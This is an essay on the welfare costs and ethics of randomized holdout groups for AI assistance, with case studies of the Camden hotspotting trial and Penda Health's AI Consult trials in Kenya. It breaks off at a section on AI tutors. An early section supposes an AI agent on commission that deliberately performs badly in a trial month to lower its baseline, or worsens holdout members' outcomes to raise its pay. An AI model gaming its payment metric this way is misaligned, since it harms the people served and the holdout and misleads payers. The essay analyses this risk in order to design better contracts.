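# Withholding AI assistance from randomized holdout groups: welfare costs and ethics

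## Why a fair baseline leaves some people without the AI

A randomized holdout is a group of people chosen at random to go without a service, so that researchers can use their outcomes to estimate how everyone else would have fared without it. Medical researchers call it a control group and have long used it to find out whether drugs work. The same kind of estimate is needed when someone wants to pay for the results of an AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts on someone's behalf over time. An insurer might, for example, pay for the improvement an agent makes in the welfare of the person it serves, called its principal. The insurer can measure how the principal is doing, but it has to estimate how the principal would have been doing without the agent, and this estimate is called the baseline. A holdout provides a good baseline, but its members go without help that might have benefited them.

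### Paying for a difference

The simplest contract multiplies a price by a gap:

*payment = rate × (outcome − baseline)*

Suppose welfare is measured from 0 to 100, the agent earns $10 for each point above a baseline, and the principal would be at 60 without the AI. With a baseline of 60, an agent that raises the principal to 65 earns $50 for five points of real help. But if the contract sets the baseline from an initial trial month, the agent can work badly that month and bring the principal down to 50. It can then earn $110 by raising the principal to 61, only one point above where they would have been without the AI.

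| What the agent does | Later outcome | Recorded baseline | Payment | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps throughout | 65 | 60 | $50 | 5 |
| Lowers the baseline, then helps a little | 61 | 50 | $110 | 1 |
| Lowers the baseline, then lets the principal recover | 60 | 50 | $100 | 0 |

The payment in the last row is twice that in the first, but the extra money brings no added benefit, and the result is worse if the bad month is counted. This can happen without malice. The money may go to the company that runs the agent, but if that company tunes the agent to bring in more of it, the tuning will favor whichever route is cheaper.

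Utilities have used this formula for years in demand response programs, which pay customers to use less power when supply is short and measure the saving against an estimate of what they would have used. Because customers are paid for using less, they gain from a baseline that is too high. Ellman and Xiao (2021), in *Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines With Uncertain Event Schedules*, calculated how much they gain when the baseline is an average of their recent ordinary days. With a five-day average, wasting one kilowatt-hour raises the baseline by a fifth of a kilowatt-hour, and the customer is paid for that increase at every event whose baseline includes that day. If the rebate is 50 cents per kilowatt-hour and the customer expects two such events, the waste earns 20 cents, so it is profitable if the wasted power costs less than that. Ellman and Xiao note that automated controls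 acting for the customer could also manipulate the baseline this way, which is close to the case of an AI agent.

Some customers did manipulate their baselines. FERC (2013), the US federal energy regulator, examined a large paper mill in Rumford, Maine, and the firm that helped it take part in New England's program. According to a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation of ISO New England* (2013), FERC found that the scheme involved turning down on-site generators for no economic reason, which made the mill's normal draw on the grid look larger than it was. Manipulation may be more common than a few prosecutions suggest. Chen and Kleit (2016), in *Money for Nothing?*, found that official baselines could be systematically higher than the paper's own estimates of what participants would have used, especially for participants with experience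 of the program. They thought manipulation was the likely reason.

### Two weak baselines

A before-and-after comparison uses the principal's starting point as the baseline. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), a paper on AI safety, distinguishes this "starting state" from the "inaction" baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. Payment for welfare calls for the inaction baseline. The starting state is a fair substitute only if the principal's welfare would otherwise have stayed the same. For people who seek help, it usually would have changed, because they come at a bad moment and many bad moments pass on their own.

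A program in Camden, New Jersey, shows how large the error can be. Nurses, social workers and health workers visited patients who were often hospitalized, and the results looked so good that other cities copied the program. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, then randomly assigned 800 such patients to the program or to usual care. Among patients in the program, admissions fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrollment and the six months after, but they fell by about as much among the patients left out. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the program group had returned to the hospital, against 61.7% of the others. A contract based on before-and-after results would still have paid for the whole 38-point drop. Finkelstein told MIT News (*In health care, does "hotspotting" make patients better?*) that health programs of this kind are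 "almost by construction" prone to this error, which statisticians call regression to the mean, because they step in when a patient's health or costs are unusually bad.

Some such contracts already cover AI. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs US public insurance for older people, scheduled its ten-year ACCESS scheme to start on 5 July 2026. ACCESS pays for technology-supported care of chronic illness, including care that uses AI. Under CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, an organization can earn up to $360 for a patient's first year in the track for early heart, kidney and metabolic disease. CMS holds back half of its share of the payment until it knows the results. A patient counts as a success on blood pressure if the systolic reading ends below 130 mm Hg or has dropped by 15 mm Hg from the patient's starting value, which the paid organization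 submits.

CMS has a decent reason for this design, because organizations would avoid the sickest patients if pay depended only on reaching a fixed level. CMS also recognizes that first readings can mislead, and its *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* has a rule for removing patients whose blood pressure rises only in the clinic and who turn out not to have hypertension. But a patient who does have hypertension, and whose first reading was unusually high for them, stays in, and part of the later drop will be a return to their usual blood pressure.

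The other obvious baseline is the agent's own forecast. An AI that knows its principal well might predict the no-AI outcome better than any average could. But it would also be setting its own pay, since each point it took off the forecast would earn it $10. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to make such forecasts truthful for electricity. Customers forecast their own use, and the program then randomly chooses which of them to call on to cut it. Those it calls earn a reward for every unit they use below their forecast, while the rest pay a penalty if they use less than they forecast. Inflating the forecast therefore increases the reward for customers who are called, but those who are not called lose money because they must either buy power they do not want or pay the penalty.

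Suppose power costs 10 cents a unit, the reward is 30 cents a unit, and the penalty is at least the price of power. A customer who overstates their forecast by one unit gains 30 cents if called and otherwise loses 10 cents by using an extra unit of power to avoid the penalty. Overstating is unprofitable on average only if the chance of being called is at most one in four, so at least three quarters of customers, on average, have to sit out each event. Applying the same idea to an AI agent would mean testing its forecasts on people randomly left unserved, so a holdout would still be needed.

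### What random assignment adds

When a coin toss decides who gets the AI, the choice doesn't depend on health, motivation or luck. Two large groups formed this way start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, and later events that affect everyone, such as a recovery or a recession, affect both groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this with an organization in which AI use and performance rise together. The people who took up the AI may have been more motivated, or management may have changed something else in the same months. Random assignment removes both explanations. It also means that the baseline for an agent on commission comes from people the agent isn't helping, so a bad trial month or a pessimistic forecast can't change it.

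The treatment effect, written τ, is the average difference that the assistance makes to a person's outcome. The withheld welfare is the benefit that people in the holdout would have had from the assistance, and it equals τ multiplied by the number of people in the holdout. In Camden the holdout had 401 members. The adjusted estimate was that the program raised readmissions by 0.82 percentage points, so the best guess is that about three fewer people in the holdout were readmitted because they went without it, and the withheld welfare was slightly negative. But the 95% confidence interval included a benefit as large as 5.97 points, in which case the program would have prevented about 24 readmissions in the holdout.

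That spread comes from chance in which patients were assigned to each group. The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray if the same trial were repeated many times with new random assignments; the Camden interval implies about 3.5 points. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Finkelstein and colleagues calculated that their trial had 80% power to detect a 9.6-point fall in readmissions, its minimum detectable effect. The trial would probably have missed a fall of 4 points. An average can also hide a benefit to some patients. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the data in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* and found that patients who participated more had lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days. This evidence is weaker than the main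 comparison because the level of participation was not randomly assigned.

All of this assumes that the holdout group actually goes without the assistance. Contamination means that its members get the assistance, or its effects, by another route. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026), which reports interviews with 16 experts who run trials of AI, uses the word only for control participants who use a forbidden AI directly, and calls it spillover when the effects reach them through colleagues or classmates. One expert pointed out that a patient in the control group of a drug trial probably can't get the drug, whereas anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. When the assistance works, both contamination and spillover raise the baseline and make the agent look less useful than it is. Holdout members then lose less by being in the group, but the trial provides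 weaker evidence.

Holdout members always have some alternative to the AI. In Camden they had usual care, and in ACCESS they keep every ordinary Medicare service. τ is relative to that alternative, so they give up less when the alternative is better.

### Three costs to the people left out

The most obvious drawback of withholding the AI is that people in the holdout group may miss out on its benefits. Withheld welfare measures this loss, which is zero if the AI would have made no difference to them and negative if it would have harmed them. Nobody knows beforehand whether the AI will help, and there would be little point in measuring if they did.

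Even when the total harm is small, people can still object to being treated unequally by chance. Two people with the same illness ask for the same help, and a random number decides which of them gets it. In its first year, ACCESS plans to assign one applicant in ten to the control group, and CMS's notice warns patients that they may be ineligible to enroll with any participating provider for 12 months. Telling patients about the lottery beforehand protects them, but those who object to it have no other way into the scheme, so they can only consent to a gamble on terms set by someone else. A lottery can be defended as the fairest way to share something scarce, but that defense is weaker for software, which can often serve one more person at very little cost.

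The third cost appears only when the holdout also sets the agent's pay. Even a well-measured baseline can create bad incentives. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* describes a robot that is rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal and penalized for leaving the world different from how it would have been without the robot. The robot might rescue the vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away. With a holdout, the problem is that the agent's pay depends on its principals' outcomes minus the holdout's, so it rises when the principals do better but also when the holdout does worse.

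The agent can earn more by harming a holdout member than by helping a principal. Suppose there are 900 principals and a holdout of 100, and the agent is paid $10 per point for each principal, or $10 × 900 × the gap between the two group averages. If one principal gains a point, the agent earns $10 more. If one holdout member loses a point, the baseline drops by a hundredth of a point for all 900 principals, and the agent earns $90 more. A smaller holdout leaves fewer people without the AI but increases what the agent earns from each point a holdout member loses.

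This is deduced from the payment formula, not observed in any AI system. The nearest evidence comes from people. *Sabotage in Tournaments* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants competed for a higher wage, and both effort and sabotage increased as the gap between the wages widened. Holdout members are not the agent's rivals, and an agent that cannot identify or reach them can do little to harm them deliberately. But it may still harm them unintentionally. If an agent secures scarce clinic appointments for its principals, other patients wait longer, including some in the holdout. The agent is then paid both for its principals' gains and for the holdout patients' longer waits.

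CMS avoids most of this by using its control group for evaluation and basing pay on each patient's starting point, so no organization earns more this year because a control patient got worse. However, pay then depends on a before-and-after comparison, the kind that was off by 38 points in Camden.

### What the baseline buys

The first reason to leave some people without the AI is to pay the right amount for what it does. In Camden, roughly all of the improvement in the before-and-after comparison disappeared in the randomized one, so a payer who relied on the before-and-after figure would have spent everything on recoveries that would have happened anyway. Before-and-after comparisons can also lead to underpayment, because an agent that keeps a declining patient stable has helped a great deal even though the patient hasn't improved.

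A holdout can also reveal harm. If patients like those in Camden would improve by 38 points on their own, a program that reduced their improvement to 30 points would still look like a success to everyone involved, including the patients. Only a comparison with people outside the program could reveal the harm, and only if there were enough of them, since a small trial misses harms as easily as benefits.

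Later users can also benefit from what the evaluation finds. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, the government may consider expanding ACCESS or making it permanent if the evaluation shows better care at no extra cost, or lower cost with no loss of quality, and the agency's actuaries certify the finding. Making a tenth of the first applicants wait a year could therefore determine what far more people are offered afterwards. CMS may also reduce or drop the control group in later years, depending on enrollment and on how well the evaluation can detect an effect. But findings about AI go out of date quickly. Several of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described models that changed in the middle of a study, and even a precise estimate is of little use to later users if the system it measured is no longer in use.

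Hardly any of this benefit goes to the holdout group in particular. Payers get accurate bills and later users get better-tested help, but the people who made both possible went without the AI. They were better off only if it turned out to be harmful. How much welfare is it acceptable to withhold for a clean baseline, and who may impose that loss on the holdout group?

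## Clinical equipoise and an AI tool in Kenyan clinics

Under a long-standing rule in medical ethics, researchers may leave people without a treatment only while nobody knows whether it is better than what those people would otherwise get. Ethicists call this uncertainty equipoise. While it holds, nobody is knowingly giving the holdout group the worse option. Applying the rule requires deciding whose uncertainty counts and how much evidence is enough to end it. Both questions came up in Nairobi in 2025, when a chain of clinics twice gave an AI tool to only a random half of its clinicians.

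### From one doctor's doubt to a profession's disagreement

In the 1970s, the legal scholar Charles Fried argued that doctors owe each patient the treatment they believe is best. In his view, an individual doctor may randomly assign a patient to treatment A or B only if that doctor has no preference between the two for that patient.

Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, took the term "equipoise" from Fried but argued that its usual meaning would rule out almost every trial. That meaning, which Freedman called theoretical equipoise, requires the evidence for treatments A and B to balance exactly. Such a balance seldom exists even at the start, because researchers propose a trial of B when they have some reason to think B is promising. If it does exist, the first results upset it. The last pair of patients adds no more statistical evidence than the first pair,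 so a doctor who would feel obliged to stop just before the end should also feel obliged to stop after two patients.

Suppose a doctor considers every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely for each of two treatments, A and B. One patient then recovers on B, and another fails to recover on A. The probability that B is the better treatment is now five in six. Under the strict rule, this doctor could not enroll a third patient, even though no profession would change its practice because of two patients.

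Freedman had other objections to the strict rule. A doctor may prefer one treatment because of a hunch, or because of the way someone happened to graph the interim results. Treatments also differ in several respects at once, such as effectiveness and side effects, and no common scale exists on which these could balance exactly. Freedman also raised a practical problem, citing a breast cancer trial that ended because it could not enroll enough patients. Its investigators thought this was largely because they themselves were not in equipoise.

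Freedman proposed clinical equipoise instead, meaning honest disagreement among experts about which treatment is better. Doctors who favor one treatment may still take part in a trial, provided they recognize that colleagues they consider responsible and competent favor the other. They may even admit that they would want their preferred treatment for their own families. Freedman reasoned that good medicine is produced by the profession collectively. Doctors earn their licenses by learning what the profession has tested in public, and a hunch that would not persuade their colleagues has no special authority over a patient's care.

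Clinical equipoise requires that experts disagree when the trial starts, and that the trial be designed so that a successful result can reasonably be expected to settle the disagreement. The second condition matters in Nairobi. Equipoise ends when the people who can see the results believe that no open-minded clinician who knew them would still favor the treatment that is doing worse.

This rule allows many more trials, but some participants may still be worse off. A doctor can choose a treatment for one patient on a best guess, but changing the profession's mind takes much stronger evidence. Until that evidence exists, a trial can keep assigning people to an option that most experts consider worse. Expected withheld welfare can therefore be well above zero while clinical equipoise still holds.

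### Whether a trial owes people the best treatment

The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody rejected both versions of the rule because both are based on the idea that a trial is a form of medical care. Researchers run trials to gain knowledge that will help future patients, and for that purpose they do things that no doctor treating a patient for the patient's own good would do, such as choosing treatments by lot or taking blood samples that the patient doesn't need.

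On this view, the duty to provide the best treatment applies only to medical care. Researchers have to ask a question worth answering, keep the risks low and in proportion to the knowledge gained, obtain real consent and avoid exploiting anyone. They could withhold a proven drug from people with mild headaches, if those people agreed and lost little. Miller and Brody also worried that talk of equipoise encourages participants to believe that the trial is designed to benefit them.

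Paul Miller and Charles Weijer defended the duty of care. They argued that a sick person relies on a doctor's greater knowledge and power, even when the doctor is also running a trial. In their view, Freedman's rule helps an ethics committee decide whether a trial may go ahead, while Fried's concerns what a doctor may offer an individual patient. Weijer also proposed judging the parts of a trial separately. The treatments being compared must meet the equipoise test, while procedures that serve only research, such as the blood samples, must have risks that are small and in proportion to what researchers learn from them.

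If the duty comes from trust, it will not apply equally to every AI holdout. A person who has never used an AI agent has no relationship with the company testing it. Someone who has relied on the agent for months, perhaps to manage medicines or money, is more like a patient, so moving them into a holdout needs a stronger justification than withholding the agent from someone who has never used it.

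The philosopher Alex John London keeps the idea of expert disagreement but applies it to each patient. In his view, researchers may randomize a patient between treatments A and B if at least a reasonable minority of informed experts would recommend each one for that patient, or if the experts have not yet formed a view. If a patient has another condition that A would aggravate, every expert would choose B, and researchers may not randomize that patient even though experts remain divided about everyone else with the same illness. Where experts are split, London considers it paternalistic to stop a patient from joining the trial, since the patient could have received either treatment depending on which doctor they chose.

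### A second opinion for clinical officers

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check the officer's notes for mistakes during the visit. The officer sees a green check mark if there is no concern, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up for a serious one. The officer has to acknowledge the red pop-up but still makes every decision.

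WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. Njeri said that on any other day she would have sent him home.

Penda had used an earlier version of the tool since February 2024, so the later studies withheld a new version of something the clinics already had. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, reports a review of 1,469 records from the early version's use across the 16 clinics in summer 2024. That version gave advice only when a clinician asked for it, which happened in about 60% of visits. Penda's own staff audited 100 cases and were able to score 99, rating 85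 of them 4 or 5 out of 5. They found none unsafe.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version of AI Consult to a random half of the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared the 57 officers who had the tool with the 49 who did not, across nearly 40,000 visits. For a sample of 5,666 visits, 108 physicians rated the notes without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main period, which began in March, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

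In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain this difference. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

Part of the tool's measured effect came from the efforts of Penda's managers to encourage its use. In the first month, when officers had the tool but little encouragement to use it, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then coached the officers, appointed enthusiasts in each clinic and showed officers how often they acted on alerts compared with their colleagues. The later figures measure the combined effect of the tool and this campaign, which matters to anyone who wants to pay the tool's maker based on the tool's own effect.

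### Had the error study settled the matter?

A second trial at Penda enrolled its first patients on 22 April, four days after the first study ended, and again left about half the officers without AI Consult. If the first study had already shown that care was better with the tool, the second withheld it from more than 4,600 patients whose clinic had good reason to think it would benefit them.

Fried's rule would have made the second trial hard to defend. All 36 officers in the AI group who answered Penda's survey said the tool improved their care, and three quarters called the improvement substantial. Under the rule, a clinician who believed that could not accept random assignment that might take the tool away. The rule might have blocked even the first study, because the audit of the earlier version had already given Penda's leaders confidence in the tool. OpenAI also seemed to have little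 doubt about the model, since in its account of the study it described the remaining problem as a gap between what models can do and how people use them.

Freedman's rule is more lenient. Korom and colleagues published their results in July 2025, when the second trial finished enrolling, so the wider profession had not seen them in April. A company should not be able to preserve equipoise by delaying publication, and under Freedman's rule it can't, because the test is whether an open-minded clinician *who knew the results* would still favor the old way of working.

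Such a clinician could probably have accepted all the numbers published from the first study and still doubted that patients were any healthier. The physicians in that study judged only the notes, and Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, point out that a review of records misses whatever the clinician never recorded. Officers with AI Consult also wrote longer notes, so a rater might have scored the same care higher because it was better described. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. The typical visit took 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it, a meaningful difference in a busy clinic. OpenAI had also funded the study, selected the raters and taken part in the analysis.

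PATH (2025), the health nonprofit that sponsored the second trial, similarly said it launched the trial because earlier trials of such tools had relied largely on simulated cases and past records. The first study had made it harder to deny that officers with the tool produced better plans on paper, but it had not settled whether those plans made people healthier. The conclusion is the same under London's test for a typical patient with a cough or a rash, since informed experts could reasonably differ about whether a visit with AI Consult would leave that person better off.

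Miller and Brody would care more about how much the patients stood to lose and whether they had agreed to it. The expected loss was small, and the control patients kept their ordinary care. In the first study, the ethics committee decided that Penda's general consent form was enough, partly because patients would receive the care they would have received anyway during the phased rollout. In the second, research assistants obtained written consent from each patient.

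That argument is weak, because Penda had chosen to phase the rollout by random assignment. Any organization could excuse a holdout this way by building one into its launch plan. Patients at about 22% of the eligible visits had not agreed to the form, and Korom and colleagues left those visits out of the analysis. Refusing kept a patient's records out of the study, but random assignment still determined whether the patient's clinician had the tool.

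### Better plans, similar outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports the second trial, which randomized 103 clinical officers across 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of family physicians made these judgments without knowing which group the patient was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

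These raw figures lean slightly against the AI, but the main adjusted estimate leans in its favor: the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment takes account of which clinic and which officer each patient visited, and the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, an imbalance like this can reverse the overall comparison, as in this invented example:

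| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both together | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The AI does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients come from the clinic with sicker people. In the real trial, the estimates favored the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each was very uncertain. The best overall estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, and the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more. At that estimate, using the AI for the 4,654 patients in the holdout would have prevented about 23 treatment failures. It could have prevented as many as 60, or slightly increased the number of failures.

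A payer who compared the two groups' raw averages would have concluded that the AI did a little harm, but under the adjusted estimate the payer would have owed money for a small benefit. Randomizing 103 officers does not guarantee that the two groups' patients are alike, even if each officer sees many patients. A contract based on a holdout like this one needs to fix the method of adjustment before anyone sees the results.

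The officers' decisions did look better to the panel that reviewed 2,000 visits. The odds that the panel would judge a treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high with the AI, and the result for diagnoses was similar. The University of Birmingham, one of the institutions involved, titled its press release *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that the model cost to run.

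Better decisions may still have helped patients. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and PATH's chief AI officer, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Agweyu and colleagues give a similar figure, more than 100,000, for modest differences in rare events such as hospitalization and death.

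Together, the two studies suggest how much correcting treatment errors improves patients' health. The tool prevented about seven treatment errors per 100 visits in the first study and, by the best estimate, half a treatment failure per 100 in the second. If both figures were right, it would take about 14 corrected errors to prevent one failure, but the second trial's results are also consistent with the corrections preventing none. The comparison is rough because the studies defined their outcomes differently and the second did not include the coaching campaign.

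Still, the other evidence is consistent with few treatment errors leading to treatment failures. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI, yet only about 2% of patients in the second trial's control group had a treatment failure. Most of these errors evidently cause no harm within two weeks. Many patients have infections that clear up whatever the clinician prescribes, and some of the harm from bad treatment, such as damage from uncontrolled blood pressure, takes years to appear.

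Hypertension is a useful check because the benefits of treating it are well established. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that AI Consult improved its diagnosis or treatment, even though the panel gave higher marks to treatment plans made with the tool. Officers newly diagnosed hypertension in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with the tool and 5.5% without it, and started treatment in 17% of those new cases with the tool and 24% without it. Both rates were lower with the tool, the opposite of what one would hope, but chance could explain the differences.

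Some good decisions can make the measured outcome worse. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate ones. They suggest that patients were judging whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. If an officer rightly refuses an antibiotic, the dissatisfied patient may soon come back, and the second trial would have counted that visit as a treatment failure if the symptoms persisted. An agent paid to reduce such failures would have some reason to allow the antibiotic, while one paid for highly rated plans would have some reason to improve the notes instead of the care. Ratings of decisions are a reasonable basis for payment only where other research has already linked the rated decision to people's health.

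Abaluck and colleagues studied health workers' decisions without withholding AI assistance from any patient. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Each patient therefore had both an unassisted plan and an assisted one, and on-site physicians assessed them without knowing which was which. This design works well for measuring decisions but cannot measure the effect on health, because a patient can follow only one of the plans.

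Measuring the AI's effect on health still requires withholding it from some patients, and the Kenyan trial that did so falls short of Freedman's second condition. Halving treatment failures was a lot to expect from advice that clinicians could ignore. A review of 1,000 visits with red alerts found that officers had fully followed the advice in only a fifth. The trial was therefore likely to end without a clear answer even if the tool helped. Its results made a large benefit unlikely, and the researchers found no sign of a safety problem, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms. But experts could still disagree about whether AI Consult makes patients slightly healthier, and a small benefit was the most plausible kind from the start.

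The researchers considered a larger trial but decided against it because of cost and logistics. In a trial of 139,000 people with equal groups, about 69,500 would have gone without the AI. At five additional treatment failures per 1,000 people, withholding it would have led to roughly 350 more failures. A precise answer might justify that harm if millions of later patients benefited, but it would concern a model that clinics had probably stopped using.

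### Warnings that nobody saw

In the first study, Penda kept the tool running for officers in the control group, in what Korom and colleagues call shadow mode. The model processed their notes and produced alerts as usual, but the software stored the alerts without displaying them. In the second trial, Agweyu and colleagues disabled AI Consult for the control group, and they report no hidden alerts.

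Shadow mode let Penda count how often visits ended with a red alert unresolved, both for officers who could see the alerts and for officers who couldn't. At first the rate was between 35% and 40% in both groups, which showed that officers with the tool were often missing or ignoring its most serious warnings. This prompted the coaching. The rate then fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

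It also meant that Penda's computers held specific warnings about patients that their clinicians never saw. Staff filed five safety reports about patients in the control group during the study. In three of them, reviewers judged that the hidden red alerts might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen and followed them. One case was a missed anemia work-up, and another was an unsafe prescription for a newborn. The third involved a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart, who died. The model had produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the patient's heart and lungs.

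These cases do not show that hiding the alerts caused more deaths overall. Seven reports were about patients in the AI group, and in three of those the tool had also given advice that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen or followed it. One of those three patients, an infant with low oxygen levels, died early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. Twelve reports are too few to compare the groups, and the reviewers judged the cases in hindsight. But the ethical problem would remain even if the totals had favored the control group.

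Clinical equipoise applied to the choice between working with AI Consult and working without it. Once the model had flagged a danger in a particular patient's notes, the choice became whether to tell that patient's clinician. It is hard to imagine an expert recommending that the clinician not be told when the patient has chest pain and a racing heart. On London's test, that patient was outside equipoise as soon as the model raised the alert, however divided the profession still was about the tool. Miller and Weijer's argument supports the same conclusion, because the patient had trusted Penda with their care. Freedman made a related argument that investigators who agree not to look at a trial's interim results are acting unethically in the same way as if they failed to call the laboratory for a patient's test results.

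Penda has a serious defense. Nothing indicates that anyone there read the alert at the time, and the software was logging thousands of responses a day. The young adult received the care they would have received if AI Consult had never existed. Switching the tool off, as in the second trial, would also have left them without a warning, so the loss of welfare would have been the same. Processing a patient's notes cost about 4 cents in the second trial, and it would be odd if the whole moral difference between the two designs depended on whether the clinic spent that money.

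Shadow mode does make it easier to help control patients. With the tool off, nobody can tell which of them are losing the most by going without it, but in shadow mode the software has already identified them, and passing on a warning would take almost no effort. Most people think a duty to help becomes stronger when the need is specific and helping is very easy.

But Penda could not have shown every red alert and still had a control group. In the main period, roughly 4,500 of the 11,217 control visits ended with at least one red alert. Most of these can't have been emergencies, and an alert was far from proof of a mistake. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of the visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, but also in 34% of those that ended with a green check mark.

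A better design would set a much higher threshold before the study starts, limited to signs of immediate danger to life, and show alerts above it to clinicians in both groups. These alerts would be rare, so the study would lose little precision. It would have little chance of measuring the tool's effect on deaths anyway, since the second trial recorded six in total. Yet these alerts probably account for much of what any one person in the holdout stands to lose. Control patients would, however, receive some of the tool's most valuable help. This deliberate contamination would reduce the measured effect, so an agent on commission would be underpaid for its rescues unless the contract counted them separately.

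Researchers could save the notes for everything below that threshold and run the model on them after follow-up ends. They could still compare unresolved alerts between the groups then, but Penda would have needed another early sign that its officers were ignoring the tool, such as the officers' own records of which alerts they had acted on. Patients would be no worse off than in shadow mode, and the clinic would not have thousands of live warnings on file that it had decided not to read.

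### Consent and equipoise when the treatment is software

The older rules are harder to apply to trials of medical AI than to drug trials. A drug trial can usually randomize individual patients. Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinicians, because an officer who has learned from the alerts can't set that knowledge aside for the next patient. The first study supports their concern. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35% as they learned to avoid common mistakes. But randomizing clinicians means that a patient's assignment depends on who is on duty, and declining to join the study does not change it.

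Consent also becomes harder to explain. According to Agweyu and colleagues, staff told patients that an AI tool would be used to assist clinicians during consultations, which was true for only about half of them. Miller and Brody rely heavily on consent, so for them it would matter a great deal whether patients also understood that their own clinician might be working without the tool, since agreeing to its use doesn't imply agreeing to go without it.

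Formal oversight was limited too. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. An independent board could recommend stopping the trial for safety, but the researchers set no formal rule for stopping it if the tool proved clearly beneficial, reasoning that AI Consult only advised clinicians. That reasoning seems hasty, because a patient can lose as much from missing advice as from missing treatment. The trial also followed CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting trials of medical AI, including details such as the system's version and how clinicians worked with it. The guideline helps readers judge a finished trial, but it does not establish when a holdout is acceptable.

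It is also less clear who the experts are. Freedman had in mind clinicians, who know what good care looks like, but the people who built AI Consult and could see its logs had much of the relevant knowledge about it. A disagreement may persist only because one side lacks the other's data. London's insistence on *informed* experts helps here because it excludes doubts that a company could remove by sharing what it knows.

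Finally, the treatment keeps changing. Both studies used GPT-4o, and Korom and colleagues name stronger models that were released too late for their study. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time and expect newer versions to reason better. If every new version automatically restored equipoise, a company could continue a holdout indefinitely by updating its software. But ruling out new holdouts altogether would leave no comparison group to show whether an update had made the tool harmful. Equipoise should depend on whether informed experts, knowing how earlier versions performed and what has changed since, would still be willing to recommend that a patient go without the current one.

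## AI tutors: trials in which access helped, did little or did harm

In 2026 researchers published three large randomized trials of AI tutors. Holdout students missed a sizable gain in mathematics in Sierra Leone and a small one in Tennessee, but at the University of Maryland they seem to have avoided a drop in grades. The Kenyan trials left open whether patients lost anything by going without AI Consult. The estimated effects in education are further from zero and include both benefit and harm.

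Education researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

### Gemini in half the math lessons

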